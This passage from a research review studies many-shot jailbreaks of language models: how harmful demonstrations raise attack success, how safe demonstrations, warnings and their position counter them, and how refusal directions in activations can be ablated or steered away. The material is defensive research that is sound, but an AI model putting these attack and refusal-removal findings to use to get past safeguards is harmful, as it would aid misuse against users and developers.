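Arora and colleagues first tested the laws on small models that they trained from scratch on sequences of symbols from five artificial sources. They then tested them on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests on these models covered reasoning questions, personality questions and a many-shot jailbreak. They left out the last tenth of each context window, because many models degraded near the end. Besides the Bayesian law and the power law, they included a power law with an extra parameter (the "bounded" law) and a logistic curve. The table gives the average error of each, as a fraction of the average measured probability:

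| Law | Seven real models | Artificial data, whole curve | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.168 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.049 |

On the real models, most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning, but only on the artificial data. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

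Matching curves can't settle whether safe and harmful demonstrations share a mechanism, mainly because several different processes can produce a power law. This would be true even if someone measured a long curve for refusals and found a perfect fit. Anil and colleagues analysed two distinct idealised mechanisms built on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, and both led to power laws.

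Averaging over requests can also produce a power law when no single request follows one. Suppose the loss on each request falls exponentially with the number of examples, *n*, as the two-source theory predicts, but at a different rate for each request. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the average loss falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *n*), which looks like a power law once *n* is large. The published curves are averages over many requests, so their shape is weaker evidence against the two-source theory than it first appears.

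Arora and colleagues also used their law to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Instruct version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough harmful demonstrations the fitted belief in the unsafe task saturated in both. They concluded that instruction tuning changed the prior without removing what the model had learned about the unsafe task. This agrees with the finding that safety training raises the intercept. However, the result applies to the training this model had received, and Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope of the same Instruct model with a different kind of training.

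In their artificial experiments, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned small models to favour one of the five sources, then fitted the curves for favoured and disfavoured sources together, with a single set of priors. Supervised fine-tuning mostly shifted the priors, and larger models needed more of it. With a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, all four laws fitted worse as training increased. No such joint fit is available for real models. Fitting the curves for refusals and compliant replies together would directly test the one-law claim.

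### Counting refusals against compliance

The in-context attack and defence of Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring both sides in one study. They tested models from 2023, including Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Its attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose steeply with the number of harmful demonstrations. The table adds the log-odds, which should rise by a constant amount per demonstration if each one is an equal piece of evidence:

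| Harmful demonstrations | Attack success rate | Log-odds | Change per added demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −4.6 | |
| 1 | 8% | −2.4 | +2.2 |
| 5 | 45% | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 10 | 87% | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| 15 | 89% | +2.1 | less than +0.1 |

The steps between one and ten demonstrations are fairly even. The first step, up to one demonstration, is much larger, though its size is uncertain because the 1% figure is rounded. The curve then levels off below 100%, as it would if some requests never succeed, regardless of the number of demonstrations. GPT-4 had a later and sharper rise, from 1% at five demonstrations to 46% at ten and 79% at fifteen. These figures are shares of requests, so a gradual rise could also mean that individual requests switch abruptly from failing to succeeding at different numbers of demonstrations.

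Wei and colleagues tested the defence with only one or two safe demonstrations, and in these tests they used other kinds of attack. One attack added an automatically generated string to the request. A single safe demonstration cut its success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 12%, and two cut it to 4%. Another attack used a second model to rewrite the request. One demonstration reduced its success rate only from 59% to 51%, and two reduced it to 48%.

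Percentages exaggerate the difference between safe and harmful demonstrations because the two started from different success rates. The harmful demonstrations started from a model that refused 99% of the time, while the safe ones started from about even odds, where a given change in log-odds changes the success rate most. The first safe demonstration lowered the log-odds of the string attack succeeding on Vicuna by 2.4, and the first harmful demonstration had raised the log-odds of attack success by about 2.2. The two effects were therefore similar in strength, although the safe demonstration changed the success rate by 48 percentage points and the harmful one by seven.

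Against the rewritten requests, the first safe demonstration moved the log-odds by only −0.3. So on one model, the measured effect of a safe demonstration varied more than sevenfold depending on the attack. Part of the larger effect, on the string attack, may have little to do with refusals. Anil and colleagues suspected that the effectiveness of this type of generated string depends on its position in the prompt, so any added text might weaken it. A plain reminder to behave safely also lowered the string attack's success rate, from 60% to 39%. These figures therefore can't be used to calculate a fixed ratio at which safe demonstrations offset harmful ones.

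Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) slightly extend the evidence on safe demonstrations in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. They searched a large collection of refused requests for the ones most similar to the user's request and put those in the prompt. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B against two attacks that disguise the request. The attacks' average success rate was 55.9% without a defence, and 18.5%, 17.6% and 16.2% with two, three and four safe demonstrations.

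The first two demonstrations together lower the log-odds by 1.7, and the next two lower them by less than 0.2. The effect seems to level off after a quick drop, but the first step is hard to interpret. The text that introduced the examples also told the model to answer safely and ethically, and Chen, Wei and colleagues didn't report the effect of that text alone. The results for single models are also noisy. On Qwen, the success rate of one attack was 34.7% with two demonstrations, 43.9% with three and 32.6% with four.

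There appears to be no published curve for safe demonstrations alone beyond a handful of shots. Nobody seems to have checked whether the loss on refusals follows a power law or what its slope would be. A useful experiment would start with a model that complies about half the time and add tens or hundreds of refusals to its prompt.

### Shot curves on newer models

The most direct recent test of the evidence account is *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). The models in it accept both images and text. Zhang and colleagues use the two-source formula, with strength *α* for a harmful demonstration and *β* for a benign one. With text attacks, the success rates were:

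| Model | No demonstrations | 4 harmful | 8 harmful | 12 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% |

The rates are high even without demonstrations because Zhang and colleagues also altered the target requests to make them harder to refuse. The table therefore shows how demonstrations add to another attack, and gives little evidence of what they do on their own.

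Zhang and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to some of their measurements and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average. This is a better test than fitting a curve to all the measurements, and it shows that success depends on the make-up of the prompt in a regular way. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian updating, because many processes produce a smooth rise that levels off. The held-out measurements came from the same set of experiments, so the test didn't involve much longer prompts.

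The curve that they fitted isn't quite the one that they derived. In simplified form, with *h* harmful and *s* benign demonstrations, the two are:

derived: log-odds = constant + *α* · *h* − *β* · *s*

fitted: log-odds = constant + *b* · *h* + *c* · *h*/(*h* + *s*)

The fitted formula uses the proportion of harmful examples instead of the number of benign ones, and it also has terms for other properties of the attack. The main mixed prompts all contained eight demonstrations, and the two formulas are interchangeable when the total is fixed. The good predictions therefore don't show whether models respond to the counts or to the proportion, and Bayesian learners can differ on this point.

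The individual figures fit the derived formula less well. If every harmful demonstration provided the same amount of evidence, each group of four should shift the log-odds equally. For GPT-5.4, the three groups shifted them by 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The smaller shifts after the first group could mean that later examples repeat what earlier ones showed, or that even the harmful source complies only part of the time, which the theory allows.

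With two harmful and six benign demonstrations in one of their mixed prompts, GPT-5.4's success rate was 12.2%, close to its 10.8% with no demonstrations. The six benign demonstrations roughly cancelled the two harmful ones, so each benign demonstration was about a third as strong as a harmful one. The small number of safe shots in Wei and colleagues' defence might suggest the opposite, that safe demonstrations are stronger.

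Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two sources inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They clustered the activations produced by different sets of demonstrations, and two clusters fit better than one, three or four. This is only weak evidence for two sources, because prompts that mostly lead to either refusal or compliance could produce two clusters under almost any theory.

Success rates from different papers are a poor guide to whether newer models resist harmful demonstrations better than older ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that many studies count a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. The way success rates change with the number of examples within one study is therefore more trustworthy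 than a comparison of success rates between studies.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave the models arithmetic problems in prompts that contained many examples meant to induce a particular wrong answer, and varied the length of the attack and the amount of computation spent on reasoning. More reasoning generally made the attack less successful, even without training against it. Results were mixed on requests for harmful help, where it is less clear what counts as a violation. For a reasoning model, the crossover point would depend on how long it reasons as well as on the examples in its prompt.

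## Prompts that contain both safe and harmful examples

When someone attacks a model that relies on the in-context defence, the prompt contains both safe and harmful demonstrations. If the developer puts a fixed number of safe demonstrations at the start, the harmful ones override them as the context grows. A single refusal placed after the request has worked against as many as 256 harmful demonstrations, but it may do so by changing what the model responds to. Position seems to matter at least as much as number, which is a problem for any theory based only on the number of demonstrations.

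### Safe demonstrations at the start

Wei and colleagues set their attack against their own defence on Vicuna-7B, the 2023 chat model. Each prompt began with one or two safe demonstrations, as if from a developer, and continued with one, five or ten harmful ones, as if from an attacker. The success rates are averages over three random selections of demonstrations. The last column below converts them to log-odds, which Wei and colleagues didn't do:

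| Harmful demonstrations | No safe ones | One safe | Two safe | Change in log-odds from two safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% | −2.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% | −0.4 |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% | −1.7 |

In the two-source formula, each safe demonstration supplies a fixed amount of evidence, so all three numbers in the last column should be the same. Rounding accounts for part of the variation. The 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the first change could be as small as −1.7, the same as the third. But rounding can't explain why the middle row differs from the other two.

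These results don't yet refute a constant effect on each request, because the rates are averages over many requests, and a constant effect can look very uneven in averages. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on every request. Lowering the log-odds of each by 2 cuts the success rate to 12%. If instead half the requests have log-odds of +5 and half have −5, the average is again 50%, but the same reduction only lowers it to 48%, because the requests are too far from even odds for their chances to change much.

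Measuring safe demonstrations by how many harmful ones they cancel avoids this problem. If all requests follow the same law and differ only in their starting log-odds, two safe demonstrations should cancel the same number of harmful ones in every row, however the starting points are spread. In the first row, they bring the success rate back to 1%, which is Vicuna's rate with no demonstrations, so they cancel one. In the second, they bring it down to 36%. Linear interpolation between the undefended rates at one and five harmful demonstrations gives that rate at about four, so they again cancel about one. In the third, the rate is 56%, which corresponds to a little over six harmful demonstrations, so they cancel almost four.

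The straight lines are only a rough guide, but a constant exchange rate looks unlikely, even allowing for the small number of selections behind each figure. For the rate to have stayed at one, nine harmful demonstrations would have to give 56% and the tenth would have to add 31 points, when going from five to ten adds only 42. The Bayesian learner that considers every possible rate of compliance doesn't fit well either. It treats each safe demonstration as cancelling a fixed share of the harmful ones, so two safe demonstrations should cancel about twice as many harmful ones at ten as at five, rather than the four times as many estimated from the lines.

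The results also count against the simplest form of the fine-tuning theory. In the toy learner that trains on one example after another, a refusal at the start of the prompt has almost no effect, because the model was already nearly certain to refuse. But on Vicuna, one refusal at the start cut the success rate of ten harmful demonstrations from 87% to 59%.

The second safe demonstration added little to the first. By the same straight-line method, the crossover point for the average success rate was about 5.6 harmful demonstrations with no defence, 7.9 with one safe demonstration and 8.5 with two. An attacker who can add a few more harmful demonstrations easily overcomes this defence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that harmful demonstrations can overpower the safe ones as the attacker adds more.

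### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tried the same defence against much longer attacks on Claude 2.0, also from 2023. They collected 20 refusals that the model had written, checked them by hand, and put the same 20 at the start of every prompt. The attacks had between 8 and 205 harmful demonstrations, and the test set had 256 harmful questions.

With 205 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, the 20 refusals lowered the success rate on questions about deception from 61% to 54%. This change of −0.3 in log-odds is smaller than the one two refusals produced against five harmful demonstrations on Vicuna. It may also be due to chance, since seven points would be only four or five questions if the questions were divided evenly among the four categories of harm.

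The shorter attacks are a better test of the counting theories. Prompts with 8 harmful demonstrations contained more than twice as many refusals, so a formula that weights both kinds equally would predict almost no successes beyond the model's normal rate. Anil and colleagues describe the reduction in successes as minor at every attack length. However, success rates were lower for short attacks, and a small fall from a low rate can be a large change in log-odds.

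They considered adding more refusals as the attack grows, but judged it impractical to adjust the defence to the size of the attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether 205 refusals would offset 205 harmful demonstrations.

A written warning worked far better. Anil and colleagues put a paragraph before the prompt telling the model that the coming question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse, and added a one-sentence reminder after the question. The attack's success rate at 205 harmful demonstrations fell from 61% to 2%, a change in log-odds of −4.3. The two defences also differed in position, since all the refusals came before the attack and part of the warning came after it, so this result doesn't establish that instructions are stronger than examples. Without a test of the opening paragraph alone, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reminder.

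The choice of refusals may matter too. In work on retrieving safe examples, Chen, Wei and colleagues tested fixed refusals against an attack that the refusals didn't resemble. The attack's average success rate across three models fell only from 53% to 41%, and on Qwen it rose from 43% to 48%. Four refusals of requests disguised in the same way as the attack brought average success rates below 10%. These prompts contained no harmful demonstrations, but if a refusal's effect depends on how closely it resembles the request, the number of safe demonstrations needed to offset a harmful one will vary between prompts.

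### One refusal after the request

Wei and colleagues had suggested that a developer could put safe demonstrations after the conversation instead of before it. Chen and colleagues tested this with their single fixed demonstration, which consists of a harmful request unrelated to the target and a short refusal. They placed it at three points in prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations, on Llama-3.1-8B. The changes in log-odds are again calculated from their success rates:

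| Position of the safe demonstration | Attack success rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None in the prompt | 63.5% | |
| Start | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Middle of the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| After the target request | 4.2% | −3.7 |

The number of safe and harmful demonstrations can't explain this difference, because all three defended prompts contain 32 harmful demonstrations and one safe one. A sum or a proportion is the same in any order, but the same refusal was about 16 times as strong at the end as at the start. Using more safe examples made much less difference. The ordinary in-context defence, which Chen and colleagues list as inserting ten safe examples, lowered the success rate only to 55.0% in their tests.

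The evidence theory could survive with an extra assumption, that later demonstrations carry more weight:

log-odds of compliance = constant + *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *e* is positive for a harmful demonstration and negative for a safe one, and the weight *w* grows as the demonstration gets closer to the reply. Finding that the same weights fit both kinds of demonstration would be good evidence for a single learning process. Researchers could estimate the weights by moving harmful demonstrations to different positions, then use them to predict the effect of moving a safe one.

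The position test can't serve this purpose as it stands, because moving the safe demonstration from the middle of the prompt to the end changes two things. The demonstration gets closer to the reply, but it also separates the reply from the target request, which otherwise ends the prompt. The test lacks a comparison with the safe demonstration immediately before the target request, where it would be close to the reply without coming between the two.

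### What is the model answering?

When a different request and its refusal follow the target request, it isn't obvious which request the model's next reply answers. Chen and colleagues give the order of the parts and the wording of the safe demonstration, but not the chat format around them. If the demonstration is a separate exchange, the target request has gone unanswered and the conversation already ends with an assistant reply. If it is text inside the user's message, the model must infer which of the two requests to answer. In either case, the model could continue the refusal or respond to the wrong request. The judge, a classifier for unsafe content, would count both as successful defences.

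Some of the results fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and don't depend on a block of harmful demonstrations. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. With the refusal at the end, their success rate was 0.0% on all four models and both sets of harmful requests. If the refusal worked by cancelling harmful demonstrations, we wouldn't expect it to do best against attacks that don't rely on them.

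The defended success rates for the many-shot jailbreak are also oddly alike:

| Model | Undefended | Refusal after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

All four models end up with success rates of about 4%. If the final refusal subtracted a fixed amount of evidence, the more vulnerable models would still have higher rates, so the refusal seems to override the demonstrations rather than being weighed against them.

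However, there is strong evidence against the idea that the refusal displaces the target request. When the same refusal followed every example question, Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and it refused harmless requests hardly more often than before. Llama couldn't have done this if it had lost track of the user's request. So if the refusal does displace the target request, it must do so mainly when the request is harmful.

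Work on ordinary tasks makes the small loss in maths more surprising. Cobbina and Zhou found that moving five demonstrations from before a question to after it changed more than 30% of answers in question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. On a news summary task, demonstrations improved 49% of a small Llama model's summaries when placed at the start of the prompt, but only 1% when placed at the end. Early placement was generally best, though some large models were exceptions. Safe demonstrations among harmful ones, by contrast, have the weakest effect when placed early. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary prompts had no opposing examples between the demonstrations and the question.

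A useful control would be to place a harmless question and its answer after the target request. If that also stopped the attack, the effect would not depend on the refusal's content. Reading the replies to see which request they address would also help.

### Longer attacks against the final refusal

Chen and colleagues increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256 and report that the defence remained stable. With the refusal at the end, the attack success rate never exceeded about 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. So in this range, a single refusal in the last position kept the success rate low however many harmful demonstrations came before it, whereas 20 refusals at the start of a prompt did little against 205 harmful demonstrations.

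The undefended figures are inconsistent, though. The paper's main results, labelled 32-shot, are 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. In the description of the length test, Llama reached its highest rate, 63.5%, at 64 shots, and Qwen rose steadily from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. If that description is right, the main results seem to be each model's peak rate rather than its rate at 32 shots. The defence made a large difference on either set of figures, but the changes in log-odds calculated from them are only approximate.

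The stability is also weaker evidence against a sum than it might seem. Qwen's undefended rate rises from 22.0% with 32 harmful demonstrations to 39.5% with 256, an increase of about 0.8 in log-odds. If the final refusal subtracted a constant amount from the log-odds and left Qwen at 3.5% with 256 demonstrations, its rate with 32 would have been about 1.5%. A rise from 1.5% to 3.5% could easily be described as stable. Llama's undefended rate stopped rising after 64 shots, so the defence had little further growth to withstand.

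### Varying number and order separately

No published study appears to vary the number and the order of refusals and harmful demonstrations independently. In the closest study, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful demonstrations with benign ones, in which the assistant gives a helpful answer to a harmless request. They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 demonstrations per prompt.

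The first experiment kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the share that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B complied much more often as the share rose, which wouldn't happen if they had learned only that the assistant complies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied whatever the mixture, so it may have no crossover point within 128 demonstrations.

Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations, *h*, and varied the number of benign ones, *m*. They summarised the results with

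log-odds of compliance = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · ln(*h* + 1) + *β*₂ · ln(*m* + 1)

Because of the logarithms, each additional demonstration has less effect than the one before. The weight on benign demonstrations, *β*₂, was −0.18 for Llama, −0.20 for Gemma, close to zero for OLMo and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. This means that 31 benign demonstrations lowered the log-odds of complying with a harmful request by about 0.6 for Llama and 0.7 for Gemma. The benign demonstrations came before the harmful ones, so they didn't reduce compliance by moving the harmful ones further from the request.

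The Bayesian learner that considers every possible rate of compliance predicts a formula of the same form, with weights of +1 on harmful demonstrations and −1 on refusals. The measured weights for benign demonstrations don't test this prediction, because an example of the assistant answering a harmless question is weak evidence of how often it refuses harmful ones. Fitting the formula to mixtures that contain refusals would be a proper test, especially if a version that uses plain counts were fitted to the same data.

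The effect of benign demonstrations also depended on training. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, that effect was gone. Safety training therefore partly determines how one kind of example offsets another, so the offset may differ between models that learn from context in the same way.

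To test the effect of order, they arranged 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when all the harmful ones came last, next to the request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. The benign demonstrations had their own effect on Gemma and Llama, so moving them could account for part of the difference in those models. They had no measurable effect on OLMo, so the position of the harmful ones is the more likely cause there.

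Harmful demonstrations thus have more effect near the request, as the safe one did in the position test. We would expect this if one process gave more weight to recent examples of either kind. But on Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies used, harmful demonstrations were about as effective in the middle as at the start, while a safe demonstration changed the log-odds about four times as much in the middle as at the start. One study moved half the demonstrations and the other moved only one, so this difference is a reason to measure the weights properly rather than evidence of two processes.

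### When an earlier refusal makes compliance more likely

All these theories assume that seeing a refusal makes another refusal more likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that the opposite can happen in current models. The study borrows a technique from social psychology, in which someone asks for too much, accepts a refusal and then asks for less. The 60 test questions asked for a negative verdict on one member of a class of institutions. In one condition, the model first received a more extreme version of the question, meant to provoke a refusal, and its reply stayed in the conversation. In another, it first answered a harmless factual question. The table shows how often four of the nine models then complied:

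| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Three other Anthropic models behaved like Opus 5. For these models, the earlier refusal can't have acted only as evidence that the assistant refuses. The second request was a milder form of the first, so the models may have treated it as a reasonable compromise. On all nine models, a refusal on an unrelated topic, which is closer to an ordinary safe demonstration, led to less compliance than a refusal on a related topic. The requests were for contentious opinions and the prompts contained no harmful demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to a many-shot jailbreak.

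The comparison with a harmless question is more troubling for research on safe demonstrations, because the harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models. On Haiku, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it lowered compliance at least as much as the refusal did, so any earlier exchange might have produced the drop seen after a refusal on those models. Wei et al., Anil et al. and Chen et al. compared prompts with and without refusals but didn't test a harmless exchange in place of the refusal, so some of the effect they measured may have had nothing to do with refusing.

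## What recorded activations show

Recorded activations could reveal whether safe and harmful demonstrations move a model along the same internal axis. Replies alone can't settle this, because two separate processes can produce the same pattern of behaviour. Researchers have recorded how activations shift as harmful demonstrations accumulate, but no published study appears to compare that shift with the one that safe demonstrations cause. There is more evidence on whether models have a single refusal axis that both kinds of demonstration could act on, and most recent work suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single axis.

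### Reading an activation along an axis

To record an activation, a researcher runs a prompt through the model, chooses a layer and a token position, and copies the vector that the model computes there. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector contains 4,096 numbers. Projecting the vector *h* on an axis *r* reduces it to one number:

projection = (*h* · *r*)/‖*r*‖

The dot product *h* · *r* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*. If *r* is the refusal direction, requests the model refuses usually have higher projections than requests it answers.

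A projection leaves out everything at right angles to the axis, so it can make two effects look more closely related than they are. Suppose activations had only three dimensions and the first was the refusal axis. If harmful demonstrations shifted the activation by (−3, 4, 0) and safe ones by (3, 0, 4), the projections would change by −3 and +3, which are exact opposites. But the cosine similarity of the two shifts would be only −0.36, because most of each shift would be off the axis, in different directions.

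Cosine similarity can also make two effects look less opposed than they are. Both kinds of demonstration lengthen the prompt and add finished exchanges, which may shift the activation whatever the replies contain. Call this common shift *c*, and suppose that compliant replies add *a* and refusals add −*a*, at right angles to *c*. The cosine similarity of the total shifts, *c* + *a* and *c* − *a*, is then

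(‖*c*‖² − ‖*a*‖²)/(‖*c*‖² + ‖*a*‖²)

The similarity is 0 if *c* and *a* are equally long and +0.6 if *c* is twice as long as *a*, even though the replies have exactly opposite effects. Researchers could remove most of the common shift by subtracting the shift that the same number of harmless exchanges produces.

Even a projection that closely tracks compliance may reflect something else. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained the differences between prompts on a harmfulness axis. Comparing the same request in different prompts avoids this problem, but to show that a change in the projection causes compliance, researchers have to change the activation themselves and see whether the reply changes.

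### The drift under harmful demonstrations

Chen and colleagues made the most direct recording of a many-shot jailbreak. They recorded activations for a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, each presented alone, and found the first two principal components, the two directions in which these activations varied most. They then put between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation at the final token along those two directions.

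With one demonstration, the activations clustered in the region of the harmful prompts. With two, four and eight, the clusters moved progressively closer to the harmless side, and with 16 the cluster was entirely on that side. This happened in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The intermediate clusters suggest that harmful demonstrations change the model's internal state gradually. Success rates alone couldn't establish this, because a smooth average can hide abrupt switches on individual requests.

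Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as vector addition, with each demonstration contributing a small and consistent displacement. The order of the clusters is not enough to show this, because they would also fall in order along a straight line if each further demonstration added less than the one before. Only the spacing would differ. If every demonstration added an equal step, the clusters for two, four and eight demonstrations would lie 7%, 20% and 47% of the way from the first cluster to the last. If every doubling added an equal step, they would lie at 25%, 50% and 75%.

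The drift also doesn't match the model's behaviour very well. At 16 demonstrations, Qwen's activations were already on the harmless side, but in the same paper the attack succeeded on Qwen less than half the time even with 32 demonstrations. Either the request used for the plot was unusually easy, or reaching the harmless side isn't enough to make the model comply.

A second limitation is that two components can show only a small part of what changes among thousands of dimensions. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) instead compared whole activations to test whether harmful demonstrations put a model in the same internal state as subtracting its refusal direction. Using Llama-3.2-1B and ten harmful requests, they measured the distance between the two states with up to 64 demonstrations in the prompt. The distance grew as the model stopped refusing,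 though it should have shrunk if the two methods worked alike. They concluded that the methods work by different means.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the distance includes every difference between the two states, even those unrelated to refusal. Suppose subtracting the refusal direction moves the activation four units down the refusal axis. With no demonstrations, the distance between the two states is 4. If demonstrations also move the activation four units down that axis, and ten units in other directions, the distance rises to 10 even though subtraction and demonstrations produce the same shift along the refusal axis. The growing distance does suggest that much of what demonstrations change lies off the refusal axis, which makes it harder to argue that one axis shared with safe demonstrations accounts for most of the effect.

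Some of the attack's apparent success in this experiment may not have been compliance. In one example from Mishra and colleagues, the model no longer refused at 64 demonstrations but misread the request and wrote something harmless.

### No matching record for safe demonstrations

Chen and colleagues plotted the drift only under harmful demonstrations. They state that a safe demonstration moves the activation back to where the model refuses, but their evidence is the fall in attack success, which many other internal changes could also produce. The part of the shared-axis claim that concerns safe demonstrations is therefore untested.

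A test of this would put safe demonstrations before the request and record the activation at the same token under several conditions: no demonstrations, harmful ones, safe ones, both kinds, and harmless exchanges for comparison. Repeating their plot with their own defence wouldn't work, because that defence puts the safe demonstration after the request, where it can't change any activation at the request.

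The result also depends on where the activation starts. With a harmful request alone, the activation is already in the harmful region, so safe demonstrations might barely move it even if they act on the same axis as harmful ones. Adding enough harmful demonstrations to move the activation about halfway to the harmless region would leave room for movement in either direction. If both kinds of demonstration act on the same axis, adding safe ones should then move the activation back along the same path. If they don't, the activation might move to a third region where the model also refuses.

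Opposing contexts can move activations in opposite directions along one axis, at least on topics other than refusal. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted an axis that separated factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then gave the model a script in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious. As the model took each side, the projections of answers to questions on that topic moved back and forth along the axis. Safe and harmful demonstrations could work similarly, by showing the assistant in one role or the other. However, both sides in the script stated explicit positions on a factual question, whereas demonstrations only show the assistant refusing or complying.

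### One refusal direction or several

To test for a shared refusal axis, researchers must first choose an axis. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues' single direction seemed an obvious choice. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that this direction worked in 13 open chat models and that removing it disabled refusal while preserving the models' general abilities.

Later studies found several directions linked to refusal, including distinct directions that Joad and colleagues described for different kinds of refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reconciles these results with the earlier finding that refusal depends on one direction. It confirmed in four models that removing one direction was enough to disable refusal, even though refusal involved several features.

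In recorded activations, all six kinds of jailbreak tested reduced the projection onto the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Since very different attacks produce a similar fall, we could learn little from a fall under harmful demonstrations about how those demonstrations work. Similarly, a rise under safe demonstrations would not be enough to show that they reverse the process behind the fall.

The number of refusal directions also depends on training. Coalson and Hong repeatedly found a refusal direction, removed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. The resulting models had several directions that could each produce a refusal independently. In such a model, safe demonstrations might strengthen one direction while harmful ones weaken another, even if both act on a single direction in an ordinary chat model.

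Refusal is also spread over token positions. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one with nearly the same wording, a few layers at a time, to see which copies made the model refuse. Across 40 pairs of prompts, copies from middle layers worked best at the position just after the word that made the prompt harmful. The effect was weaker at the tokens that followed and partly recovered at the final token. Chen and colleagues' plot uses only the final token, so it may miss the position where demonstrations most influence refusal.

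Hu and colleagues found that this earlier signal often survives attacks that add text after the request. A many-shot jailbreak puts its demonstrations before the request, so they can change every activation in the request.

Refusal signals can also differ between layers of the same model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B under several kinds of attack, including many-shot jailbreaks. The study kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered under attack, which left 378 cases for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B out of about 10,000 attempts. Under attack, some attention heads in early layers contributed much less to the refusal direction. Others in the middle layers remained active, and these layers still carried a substantial refusal signal when the model complied.

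The results of Yin and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak can succeed while part of the refusal signal remains, although the drift plot could suggest that a successful jailbreak removes the signal altogether. They pooled their attacks, so we can't tell how well their finding describes many-shot jailbreaks. If it does describe them, safe demonstrations might work by strengthening the part of the signal that remains, without restoring what the harmful demonstrations suppressed.

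### Opposite effects at nearly right angles

A direction can also suppress refusal without being the reverse of the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared the refusal direction with one for a compliant persona. They instructed the model to be compliant or the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions as the persona direction. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B's activations cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies became incoherent.

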